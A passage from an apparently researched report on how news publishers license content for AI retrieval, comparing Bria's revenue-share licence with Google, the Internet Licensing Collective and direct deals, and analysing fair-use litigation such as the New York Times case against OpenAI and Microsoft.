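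ProRata has since put more effort into supplying search tools for publishers' own sites, which gives it an audience it didn't have to recruit. MediaPost's *Publishers Tap 'Q&A Economy,' Deploy Ad-Supported Answer Engines* (2026) reports that five large publishers were taking part in the June 2026 launch of an updated search bar and advertising format. Bria has chosen to get its money from companies that already pay for software, so it may not need millions of users to produce a useful sum, but it does need those companies to pay extra for licensed news.

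### What Google pays

Google's pilot is the best available guide to what a small publisher might earn from this sort of scheme, because some of the payments are known. Google pays when it judges that a publisher's material contributed "significantly" to an answer in Gemini or in its search engine's AI features. Participating publishers see a monthly figure on their dashboard but not the calculation behind it, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Publishers can leave at any time. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looked more like legal cover than a meaningful payout.

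Google was paying about 100 publishers for AI answers by the end of September. Small and medium-sized publishers were getting less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, while one early entrant was making over $1 million a year, according to *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026). For a site with $2 million in advertising revenue, 0.1% is $2,000, which is close to the $2,500 in the Bria example, but Google has one of the largest audiences in the world.

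The pilot suggests that publishers should expect very unequal payments, and that a small site shouldn't budget for more than a minor supplement to its income. Bria's payments could be higher, though. Google chooses how much to pay, and has a reason to keep the figure low while the courts consider whether it owes anything. A bank may also value an answer about a loan much more than Google values an answer to a casual search.

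### The Internet Licensing Collective

The RSL Collective was still preparing its licence when the Reuters Institute wrote about it. It then changed its name to the Internet Licensing Collective and launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Schwartz (2026) reports in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* that its first commercial licensee is Yahoo Scout, an AI answer tool.

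Yahoo pays a single fee for access to the whole catalogue. Doug Leeds, the Collective's co-founder, wouldn't disclose the amount but said that it was tied to the buyer's revenue and that the percentage rises as revenue grows (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). A new AI company would therefore pay a lower rate than an established one. Bria's publishers get half regardless of how many customers Bria has.

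The Collective gives some uses more weight than others. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example from Digiday in which a publisher whose work helped check a fact might receive less than the Associated Press would for election results that an AI product displayed and credited to it. Bria sells its product largely as a way of checking answers, so the Collective's rules might pay less for much of what Bria's publishers supply. Bria hasn't announced any such distinction. Its customers may value fact-checking more than a Yahoo user would, so a publisher could reasonably want the two schemes to weight it differently.

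The Collective is a non-profit and charges no dues. It keeps a percentage of licensing revenue for salaries, offices and technology, as ASCAP does in music, according to WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026). If that percentage is well below 50%, publishers will probably cite it when they next negotiate with Bria. The comparison would be a little unfair, because the Collective licenses rights and leaves Yahoo to build and run the search, while Bria supplies the search as well. Publishers may be able to join both.

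### Factiva, Microsoft and Amazon

Companies were buying licensed news long before they had chatbots. Factiva, a database owned by News Corp's subsidiary Dow Jones, sells businesses access to thousands of publications and pays royalties to the publishers. In November 2024 it added AI-written summaries, for which it had licensed nearly 4,000 publications. Dow Jones negotiates the terms, tracks usage and keeps the royalty amounts private, so publishers depend on it much as they would on Bria.

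Factiva has a large advantage over Bria because its subscribers already pay for news. Bria has to persuade customers to start paying for it, or to pay twice. But Factiva also shows that this kind of business can last. Kelly used to sell a feed of a million magazine articles to Dow Jones, LexisNexis and Bloomberg for the publisher CMP Media, and described it as close to pure profit. By the time the databases bought the articles, CMP had either recovered the cost of producing them or lost money on them.

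Microsoft runs a marketplace in which publishers offer their content on stated terms and AI developers choose what to license. Payment depends on the value of the content to the product that uses it. Briefly's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?*, a repost of a Digiday explainer, gives the example of an investigation that costs more than football scores. This would improve on counting claims, which doesn't reflect what a fact cost to establish. But somebody has to estimate the difference, and if the platform does it, publishers will again depend on a buyer's judgment of what their content is worth.

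Amazon has made usage-based deals with individual publishers. In 2026 Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express in Britain, agreed to let Amazon use its content in the Nova AI model and the Alexa assistant, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). The companies didn't disclose a rate. Reach is large enough to negotiate one and to notice if the payments look wrong, but a small publisher with the same contract would have little idea whether its monthly payment was reasonable.

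### Direct deals

The largest publishers earn far more from their own contracts. According to The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, Meta's agreement with News Corp runs for at least three years and lets Meta retrieve current reporting for users and train on older material (cited in Roush, 2026, *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*). Bria would need $100 million in annual revenue for its entire publisher pool to match the Meta agreement's $50 million maximum. News Corp also has a five-year agreement with OpenAI that is reportedly worth more than $250 million.

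These sums pay for more than Bria's licence covers. The Meta deal includes both training and retrieval, and an AI company may also be paying to avoid a lawsuit or to use a famous name. No local paper could get a proportionate amount for its archive. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, said the industry was treating such deals as a baseline when they were outliers. He said anyone who expected licensing to save publishers was "absolutely kidding themselves".

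AI licensing is already adding to some publishers' revenue. Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* (2026) reports that USA Today Co., which owns many local American newspapers, increased its "other" digital revenue by nearly $19 million (125.6%) from a year earlier, to $33.75 million in the first quarter of 2026. The category also includes syndication and other partnerships, and the company didn't say how much came from AI, but it called the AI contribution notable. At People Inc., licensing and other revenue rose 26% to $40.7 million, mainly because of a deal with Meta.

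Even these companies can't forecast their AI income well. Their contracts may combine a fixed fee with payments for use, and USA Today Co. warned investors that AI revenue would be "lumpy or unpredictable" in the short term. A publisher with only the Bria licence would receive no fixed fee, only the unpredictable payments for use.

Large deals were still appearing in late November, when Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the owner of Vogue and The New Yorker had signed a multi-year agreement. Kelly thinks midsize publishers are in the hardest position. Big publishers have lawyers, and many small ones mainly want people to discover them. A regional publisher with a few dozen journalists lacks the lawyers and has less to gain from exposure. A ready-made contract is probably most useful to this kind of Alliance member.

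### Could publishers claim 15% to 35% of AI revenue?

On the day of the Yahoo announcement, Mather Economics, which sells analytics to publishers, released a much more optimistic estimate. It calculated that collective licensing could pay publishers the equivalent of 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, and that the market could be larger than American display advertising in three years. Guaglione writes that Mather started from the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and applied an economic model that includes scaling laws for training data.

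This is a projection of what publishers might receive under certain assumptions, and no AI company has agreed to pay anything like it. In Japan, *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) described it as Mather's own analysis, which suggests that no client commissioned it. But Mather's customers would gain if people believed the figure, and its release coincided with the launch of an organisation that wants to collect the money. The Collective had earlier spoken of a $100 billion opportunity. If that was an annual figure, AI companies would need yearly revenue of $286 billion to $667 billion to pay it at Mather's percentages.

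A scaling law describes how a model's prediction errors fall as developers increase its size and the amount of training text. A common form is

error = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of text, and researchers estimate the other terms from experiments. DeepMind researchers put b at about 0.28 in 2022. With that value, removing a tenth of the text raises the last term by about 3%, and removing half raises it by about 21%. Removing one newspaper's archive would make almost no difference.

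The value of the data therefore depends on how much of it the owners can withhold together. An AI company would pay almost nothing to avoid losing one newspaper's text, though it would pay a great deal to avoid losing all its text. Mather's estimate is for collective licensing, so it makes sense to consider a large group. But even 3,000 media brands own only part of the text that developers use. The owners of the rest, which includes books, code, scientific papers and forum posts, might want a share too. The formula also gives a word of careful reporting the same value as any other word.

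Estimating the dollar value of fewer errors requires a further assumption. A model that makes 3% fewer errors of this kind might earn its owner 3% more, or twice as much if it overtakes a competitor. Even a perfect estimate of the text's value wouldn't show what AI companies would pay for it, because they also have to pay for chips, electricity and staff, and they won't pay much for permission they don't legally need.

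Another problem is that scaling laws describe training, but Bria's publishers are licensing their work for retrieval. A current report on a foreclosure can be essential to answering one question but worthless as training data. Retrieval could be worth more or less than Mather's range, but a model of training can't show which.

The range would also be very hard to reach through an intermediary that keeps half. The software firm with $10 million in revenue would have to spend $3 million on Bria Exchange for publishers to receive 15% of its revenue, and $7 million for them to receive 35%. In the second case, it would have $3 million left for the AI model, its staff and all its other costs.

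## Does a company need a licence to use news articles in AI answers?

By mid-November 2026, no American court appeared to have ruled on whether a company may retrieve news articles for AI answers without permission. The case most likely to settle the question, which news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, was before a federal judge in Manhattan. A bank that gets its articles through Bria has permission to use them, whatever the courts decide. If a bank's assistant reads the open web instead, the bank could be sued, and the more it worries about that, the more it should be willing to pay for a licence.

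Copyright gives owners the exclusive right to copy their works, and fair use excuses some copying without permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

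Judges weigh the fair use factors together, and the first and fourth usually matter most. The first is whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original. In its 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, the Supreme Court stressed that courts must examine the specific use being challenged. Copying an article to train a model can therefore be fair use even if the same company's copying of it for retrieval is not.

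Copyright doesn't protect facts. Anyone may report that a lender has foreclosed on a tower, even if one reporter spent a month finding it out. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said news organisations must prove that chatbots use their prose, or that AI dilutes the market for human journalism. This is awkward for Bria, which sells support for factual claims. The legal need for its licence has to come from copying articles to produce an answer, or from answers that borrow a reporter's wording.

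### One article, copied three times

Suppose an AI company has no licence for the Ohio weekly's foreclosure story but uses it to answer the loan officer's question. The company might copy the whole story into an index, copy a few passages into the prompt, and repeat some of the story in the answer.

The index has the strongest legal precedent in its favour. Google scanned millions of complete books to make them searchable, and in 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this was fair use. Users could find which books contained a term but saw only snippets of the text. An index that leads readers to the weekly's story does something similar. The comparison is weaker if the company stores the full text and uses it to answer questions, so that nobody has to visit the weekly's site.

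The loan officer never sees the passages in the prompt. The AI company could compare this copy to those in Sega v. Accolade, a 1992 case in which a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible cartridges. The court allowed it because copying was the only way to reach the parts of the code that copyright didn't protect. The weekly could reply that the model extracts the facts to tell them to a reader, which is what the weekly does. The company has a better argument on the third factor, since the prompt may contain only a few paragraphs.

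An AI answer that repeats only the facts in a news article may not need a fair use defence. For example, "A lender has foreclosed on a downtown tower" repeats a fact from a weekly's story but none of its expression. A long summary that follows the story's order, keeps its most telling details and borrows its phrases is more likely to need that defence. In Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline (1999), the Second Circuit considered English abstracts of Japanese business news that a company sold to corporate clients. It found that most of the disputed abstracts infringed copyright but cleared those that took little beyond the facts.

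On the fourth factor, publishers have a clearer case against retrieval than against training. Training combines the foreclosure story with billions of other pages to produce a model that can also translate contracts and write code, and leaving the story out would change that model almost not at all. To show harm from training, the weekly would usually need evidence that the model had memorised its text or that AI-written articles were flooding its market. With retrieval, it can point to a specific question, the story used to answer it, and an answer that saved the reader a visit to its site, often while the story could still earn money.

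The second factor hardly distinguishes the two uses. News is largely factual, which helps the AI company both times.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked the judge in the OpenAI case to treat training and retrieval differently. It agrees that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The foundation wants chatbots to follow the licences on the pages they fetch (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text for free if they give credit, so the foundation isn't arguing for a fee.

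### What the Copyright Office said about retrieval

The US Copyright Office took a similar view of retrieval in May 2025, in the third part of its report on copyright and AI. It considered RAG less likely to be transformative when the system summarises or abridges retrieved works, such as news articles, rather than providing links. On training, the Office wrote that the fourth fair use factor would count against unlicensed use where licences were available, but might favour fair use where the barriers to licensing were insurmountable.

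The Copyright Office's report supports publishers on the use that Bria licenses, but it doesn't bind any court. The Office released a pre-publication version, and the government dismissed its head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. She has challenged her removal. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler calls the administration's later position a "sea change", because the Office treated emerging licensing markets as central, while the administration wants the court to set them aside when it considers AI training.

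### OpenAI's defence of Browse

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 the courts combined about a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein, including suits by the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on issues where the important facts are not in dispute.

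The news publishers argued that AI results substitute for their articles. Their motion quotes Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of giving links, according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026). The admission helps the publishers, since Google won its books case partly because its search helped people find the originals.

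OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) defends training and retrieval separately. When a user asks ChatGPT something that needs current information, OpenAI's retrieval feature, Browse, turns the question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's Bing, which returns links and short snippets. PPC Land's account of the motion explains that ChatGPT then chooses which pages to request. It selects relevant excerpts from those pages and writes an answer with links.

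OpenAI says Browse has a different purpose from a news article because it is a research tool that extracts facts from many sources and restates them in new words. The company describes the articles as published and highly factual. It says users never see the excerpts and the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. On market harm, the fourth fair use factor, OpenAI argues that the Google decision rules out the publishers' claim, because a reader who gets a fact from an answer and skips the article has taken nothing that copyright protects.

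This last argument is strong for a museum's opening hours, one of OpenAI's examples, but weaker for a summary of a whole story. Google also took precautions that Browse may lack. It turned off snippets for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, because one snippet could give a searcher everything they wanted. In this respect, a short news story is more like a recipe than a novel.

OpenAI says that more than 96% of the Browse copies publishers complain about were only Bing's search results, and that it never requested the pages themselves. If that is right, it could greatly reduce the number of infringements, but the judge would still have to decide about the remaining copies.

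Much of OpenAI's other evidence concerns training. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying. OpenAI also points out that over 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before November 2015, and calls them "literally, old news". Neither point is much of a defence of Browse, which looks up what has happened since a model's training ended. A search for verbatim text would also miss close paraphrasing, which is the more likely problem with summaries.

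OpenAI's evidence on web traffic is more relevant. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users' data and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the sites of The Times, the Daily News group or Ziff Davis. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised this analysis but produced none of their own. If the judge accepts the finding, publishers will have trouble proving that they lost readers and will rely more on the argument that they lost licence fees.

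On 23 October, the publishers filed a 76-page reply to OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions for summary judgment, which PayAuthors summarises in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The publishers argue that grounding an answer in an article has the same purpose as the article, which is to deliver news to readers, and that the AI companies have the burden of proving there was no market harm. They also say the companies' experts admitted that the models didn't need news articles to generalise. That would undermine any claim that training required them, but it doesn't apply to retrieval, because a system can't report yesterday's council vote without some source for it.

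### Did open websites give permission?

OpenAI's second defence for Browse is that it had an implied licence from The Times. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, where they may go. OpenAI published the name of Browse's crawler and instructions for blocking it. It says The Times waited nearly a year to block the crawler, and that until then OpenAI was entitled to infer consent.

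OpenAI relies on Field v. Google, a 2006 case from Nevada. Blake Field had posted stories on a website and sued Google for storing copies. Field knew a simple tag would have prevented this but chose not to use it, and the judge concluded that he had manufactured the dispute. A news publisher that was slow to respond to a new crawler is a much more sympathetic plaintiff.

In 2013, a judge in the same Manhattan court rejected an argument similar to OpenAI's in Associated Press v. Meltwater. The defendant collected news stories and sent excerpts to business customers. The judge assumed that robots.txt couldn't distinguish one use from another, so a site that allowed search engines hadn't agreed to other uses. OpenAI replies that it now has separate crawlers for separate uses, so a publisher can allow one and block another. The publishers answer that copyright isn't an opt-out system, and that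 they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing.

Even if OpenAI won on this point, the ruling would cover only copies made before each site blocked its crawler. Small publishers could still be seriously harmed. To keep its rights, an Ohio weekly might have to notice and promptly block every new AI crawler, which would be hard without technical staff. A paper that licenses articles through Bria would also be unwise to leave the same text open to every crawler, since that gives Bria's potential customers a free alternative and lets AI companies argue that the paper consented.

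### The government's brief

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated 1 September, strongly supports OpenAI on training. The department calls training "extraordinarily transformative" and says the judge should examine it separately from how people later use the model. It accepts that some outputs may not be transformative, such as one that reconstructs a copyrighted work, but says courts should judge those individually.

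The department doesn't address retrieval directly. It insists on considering each use separately, which helps publishers slightly, because a finding that training is fair wouldn't decide whether Browse is. But it also argues that an output can cause relevant market harm only if it is substantially similar to the original's protected expression. By that standard, most short factual summaries wouldn't count as causing market harm, no matter how many visits they replaced.

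The department worries that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and that the fees would mostly subsidise established media. Bria's pay-per-use pricing partly addresses the first concern for retrieval, because a start-up could pay for a few thousand answers rather than an entire archive. It doesn't address the concern for training, because there is no comparable unit of use to count.

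A footnote in the same document may matter more to Bria than the main argument. In it, the department says publishers can sell developers access to "real-time, pay-walled, proprietary, and other content" whether or not training is fair use. So companies like Bria would still have a business under the government's view, though they would be selling something closer to a subscription than a permission.

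Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in the OpenAI copyright case on 6 November. He had not yet ruled when Hendrix (2026) surveyed the briefs the following week in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. They include the Alliance's brief supporting the publishers, and Editor and Publisher notes that the National Newspaper Association and ProPublica co-signed it.

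### Cohere and the Westlaw case

Alliance members sued Cohere, whose business is closer to Bria's because it also sells mainly to companies. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the publishers' claim that Cohere's "substitutive summaries" copied their articles' expression, structure and style.

Judge Stein had thrown out a somewhat similar claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting seven months earlier, because works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. The rulings are compatible because the summaries in the two cases differed in how closely they followed the originals. McMahon decided only that the publishers' allegations, if true, could amount to infringement, and has not ruled on whether Cohere's use was fair. The parties have since been exchanging evidence. A magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsrooms' policies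 on using AI, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

A defeat for Cohere would probably worry Bria's potential customers more than a defeat for OpenAI, because Cohere sells software that companies install for their own staff. A bank's lawyers could more easily dismiss a ruling about ChatGPT, a consumer product with a billion users.

In September 2026 Thomson Reuters won the first American appeal over AI training and fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. Editors at Westlaw, its legal database, write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each judgment. A start-up called Ross Intelligence used material derived from the headnotes to develop its own AI legal search tool. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held that this was not fair use. In *Thomson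 Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that Ross had used them for "a highly similar purpose" and hoped to become a direct competitor.

The News/Media Alliance (2025) had filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, but its members should not read too much into the victory. The court emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and its decisions don't bind judges in New York. The ruling would be most useful against a company that used publishers' articles to build a rival news service for businesses. A bank that summarises the news for its own loan officers doesn't compete with the Ohio weekly in the same way.

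### Why a licence can count as evidence

A licence like Bria's can affect these cases even if none of the parties has signed it. Under the fourth fair use factor, a publisher may be able to count lost licence fees as harm. The leading decision, American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, came from the Second Circuit in 1994, so it binds the judges in both the OpenAI and Cohere cases.

Texaco, the oil company, subscribed to scientific journals and circulated them among its researchers, who photocopied articles for their files. When publishers sued, the two sides agreed to use one randomly chosen scientist as an example, and the publishers selected eight articles that the scientist had copied from the Journal of Catalysis. Companies could already buy permission to photocopy through the Copyright Clearance Center, which publishers had set up. The court counted the lost licence fees as harm to the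 publishers because a workable market for those licences existed. It ruled against Texaco, even though the company hadn't sold the copies and there was little traditional market for single articles.

The court limited the principle to markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It reasoned that unauthorised copying is less fair when there is a ready way to pay for it.

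The facts closely resemble the Bria arrangement. In both, a large company wants many small pieces of text for its employees' work, buying each permission separately would be impractical, and an intermediary offers to sell them together. The Copyright Clearance Center now also offers collective licences for AI systems. A bank that wants local news in its assistant will find it harder to claim that it has no practical way to pay thousands of small papers if Bria has signed enough of them. An unlicensed user could make that claim in 1990.

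The Alliance has already used its deal in this way. In August 2026 it joined two other trade associations in opposing Databricks, a data and AI company, in a case that authors brought over the use of their books in training. In their joint brief, included in the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), the associations argue that a functioning market for licensing text to AI companies exists and is growing. As evidence, they name 13 companies that have made deals, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Bria, and cite the Alliance's announcement of the Bria licence in a footnote. They also list the ProRata licence. Judge Charles Breyer was due to hear the case on 30 October.

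The list shows that licensing happens, but it doesn't separate training, retrieval and search. Bria's licence is evidence of a market for retrieval, whereas Databricks' dispute with the authors is about training. The associations also cite an estimate that the market for AI training data is worth $7.47 billion. As its title shows, the market research behind that estimate covers images, video and audio as well as text, so the figure is weak evidence of what anyone pays for articles.

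### The circularity objection

Counting lost fees as harm raises an old problem of circular reasoning. A publisher is entitled to a fee only if the use isn't fair, so a court that treats the missing fee as harm, and therefore as a reason to find the use unfair, assumes what it is supposed to decide. The fourth factor would always favour the owner, because every unlicensed user has failed to pay a fee. Dennis Jacobs, one of the three judges in Texaco, dissented partly for this reason.

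The majority's limit to reasonable and likely markets helps only partly, because companies often buy licences they may not need. The legal scholar James Gibson described the effect in 2007. A cautious company pays for a licence to avoid a lawsuit, its payment becomes evidence of a market, and the next court is more likely to decide that everyone must pay. On this view, the Bria deal could help make licences like it legally necessary.

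In 2006 the Second Circuit added another limit, in a case about a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced seven concert posters at reduced size. The posters' owner sold licences for such uses, but the court found the book's use transformative and held that an owner can't claim a transformative market simply by offering to license it. In New York, therefore, the argument over lost fees depends heavily on the first factor. Texaco applies and the fees count if retrieval has the same purpose as the article, but they may not count if retrieval is transformative.

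A use can be partly transformative and still not qualify as fair use. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts around the clock and charged business customers $500 a month to search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. In 2018 the Second Circuit found this somewhat transformative because it helped people find material they would otherwise have missed. The court still ruled for Fox News, because TVEyes' sales showed that companies would pay for such access and Fox was receiving none of the money. If Stein sees Browse as a more convenient way to get the news, this precedent could greatly help the publishers.

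Two California judges applied the circularity objection to AI training in June 2025. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria held that authors could not count the fees Meta would have paid to train on their books as market harm, because that would be circular when the use was transformative. He thought authors might instead prove harm by showing that AI-generated books were diluting their market, but these authors had offered too little evidence, and he ruled for Meta. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that even if a market for training licences developed, the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. He ruled that the training was fair use but did not excuse Anthropic's use of pirated books to build a library, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion.

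The Alliance and its partners reply that the concern about circularity applies to theoretical markets, and that this market already has buyers, sellers and published deals. They argue that Association of American Publishers members and other owners are entitled to any market that creators "would in general develop", a test from a 1994 Supreme Court case on parody. Few authors would license a parody that mocked them, but many publishers are eager to license their work to AI companies. They also say that the two California judges never considered what would happen to potential markets if every AI company copied without paying. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in the OpenAI case that relying on either ruling is a mistake. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the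 Second Circuit instead.

These replies show that the market is real, but the publishers also need to show that the use isn't transformative, because the law doesn't require a licence for transformative uses even if many companies buy one. Their case is better for retrieval, where they have a good chance of winning on the first fair-use factor. Both California rulings started from the premise that training was highly transformative, and neither judge considered a system that fetches a news story and summarises it.

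The Delaware ruling that the Third Circuit affirmed differed on licensing. The trial judge counted harm to the potential market for Westlaw content as AI training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. The judge had first found that Ross's use was not transformative, which fits the pattern in the other cases.

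### How much does the Bria deal prove?

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which is about AI training, the law professor gives Stein three reasons to disregard licensing deals. He argues that owners can't control markets for transformative uses, that deals made to buy access or avoid lawsuits don't prove a broader market exists, and that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet.

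The third reason is much weaker against retrieval. A developer may want most of the public web to train a model, but a bank's assistant needs only articles on the subjects its staff ask about. There is also less reason to suspect that Bria signed to avoid a lawsuit than there is with OpenAI's deals, because Bria's business is selling licensed material and it had no news archive to be sued over.

The point about access is harder to answer because Bria's customers get text from participating publishers, a search engine, scores and an audit log as well as permission, so it's impossible to tell from their payments what permission alone is worth. The best evidence would come from articles that are free to read online. If a bank paid Bria to use those when its own crawler could have fetched them, it would presumably be paying for either permission or Bria's software. If it paid only for paywalled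 articles, a court could reasonably treat the fee as a subscription.

A judge would also want to see sales. A template contract shows that publishers are willing to sell on certain terms, but not that anyone has bought a licence. It does make a market more likely to develop, which *Texaco* allows courts to consider. In that case, though, the Copyright Clearance Center had been licensing photocopying to companies for years before the Second Circuit relied on those licences.

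### What each ruling would do to the licence's value

The most a customer should pay Bria can be written as

maximum price = value of the service + (chance of needing permission × cost of not having it)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a bank values Bria's search, checking and records at $20,000 a year. It thinks there is a 30% chance that courts will require permission for retrieval, in which case not having a licence would cost it $100,000 a year in damages, legal fees and disruption. The licence would then be worth up to $50,000 a year to the bank ($20,000 plus 30% of $100,000), and publishers would get $25,000 if it paid that much. Competition would probably keep the price lower. The bank's exposure may also be smaller if its AI supplier has promised to cover copyright claims, as some large suppliers do.

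If the courts hold that retrieval needs a licence, the chance rises to 100% and the maximum to $120,000. This is the best outcome for Alliance members, though Bria would have to share the new demand with other licensing schemes and publishers selling directly. OpenAI and Microsoft would have strong reasons to settle. The publishers suing them claim rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, which would total $8.1 billion at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work. Customers could still use facts freely, so some might redesign their systems to give very short answers with links and argue that these need no permission.

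If courts ruled that training on news articles is fair use but retrieving them for AI answers is not, the result would be almost as good for this licence as a ruling against both, because the licence covers retrieval. It would be much worse for publishers hoping to sell their archives for training. AI companies that no longer had to pay for training might spend more on current news, or they might keep the savings.

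If the courts hold that both uses are fair, the bank's maximum falls to $20,000 and the publishers' half to $10,000. Bria could then charge only for what its customers can't get elsewhere. A trade magazine with a paywall would still have something to sell, because fair use doesn't require anyone to provide a copy. A local paper whose stories are free online would have very little to sell, unless it blocked crawlers effectively or customers cared enough about Bria's checking and records. Many of the small publishers the licence is supposed to help are in this position.

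A ruling based on implied permission would have a narrower effect. Publishers might not get damages for the period before they blocked OpenAI, but they could still charge for future use. Bria's licence would be worth more to papers that control access to their sites than to those that don't.

Stein could also decide that the facts are too disputed for summary judgment and send some or all of the questions to trial. Whatever he decides, the losing side will probably appeal to the Second Circuit, which could take a year or more. Until then, Bria's customers are partly paying to reduce their risk of being sued, and a bank's willingness to pay depends on how likely its lawyers think a claim is. Small customers that no publisher is likely to sue may well decide not to pay.

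## Are publishers joining and companies buying?

By early December 2026, neither Bria nor the News/Media Alliance appeared to have named a participating publisher, a paying customer, or an amount paid to any publisher. Some publishers and companies may well have signed up quietly, but outsiders can't tell how many.

In March the News/Media Alliance announced a product that was still in development, and Vered Horesh of Bria promised to share more "in the near future". The Alliance and Bria declined to name clients to Digiday, saying that many of the clients' AI systems were also unfinished and that clients prefer not to reveal where their data comes from.

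In June, Bria was using a web page to take requests for early access and recruit "design partners", early customers who try an unfinished product and tell the developer what to change. Design partners often get a discount or pay nothing, so even those that sign might add little to the revenue pool. On the same page, Bria urged companies to join the "enterprise teams using Bria Exchange" but didn't name any. In late June, the News/Media Alliance was still inviting members to request the form and listed no participants.

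In its August court brief, the Alliance had a good reason to mention any sales under the Bria licence, but it cited only its own announcement.

The lack of named customers doesn't prove much, since companies often keep their suppliers private. The Financial Times, which also sells articles for use in companies' AI systems, wouldn't tell Digiday who buys them. The lack of named publishers is more informative, because a few familiar names would help Bria recruit others. Bria probably had few such names or lacked permission to announce them. By comparison, ProRata has signed more than 500 publishers, including The Guardian and Time, according to *50/50 And Fair* (2026), an article by Magazine Manager, which sells software to publishers.

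Members can ask Bria for a free assessment of their catalogue's "projected earnings", which it offers on its page for text suppliers. Any projection depends on how many customers Bria expects and how many publishers will share the money, so a publisher should also ask for those two numbers.

### How much demand is there?

Citing a 2025 McKinsey report, Digiday wrote in its coverage of the deal that more than half of enterprises were actively using AI agents to retrieve information for their employees.

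McKinsey's figures on agents are weaker than that. For *The state of AI in 2025*, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,993 people in June and July of that year. Some 62% said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents, but that includes agents of every kind, and an experiment could be two programmers trying out a coding tool. Only 23% said their organisations were scaling an agent system, meaning they were extending its use in at least one part of the business. No more than 10% said they were scaling agents in any single business function, including knowledge management, which is where McKinsey places research agents and is the function closest to what Bria sells.

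A figure in an earlier Digiday article fits the claim better. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, estimated that the share of enterprises using RAG rose from 31% to 51% in 2024. But a company can use RAG only on its own contracts and manuals, so this figure doesn't measure demand for news either. Digiday acknowledged in the same article that exact data on companies' private AI systems was scarce.

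McKinsey surveyed another 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Bria is therefore more likely to find customers among big banks than small ones.

Two other results in the 2026 survey are less encouraging for Bria. Of the respondents, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A bank could build its own search and claim checker, but it would still need permission to use the articles. One in five respondents also said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. Bria's charge would add to the cost of running the model each time a loan officer asked about the news.

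### What large publishers have sold

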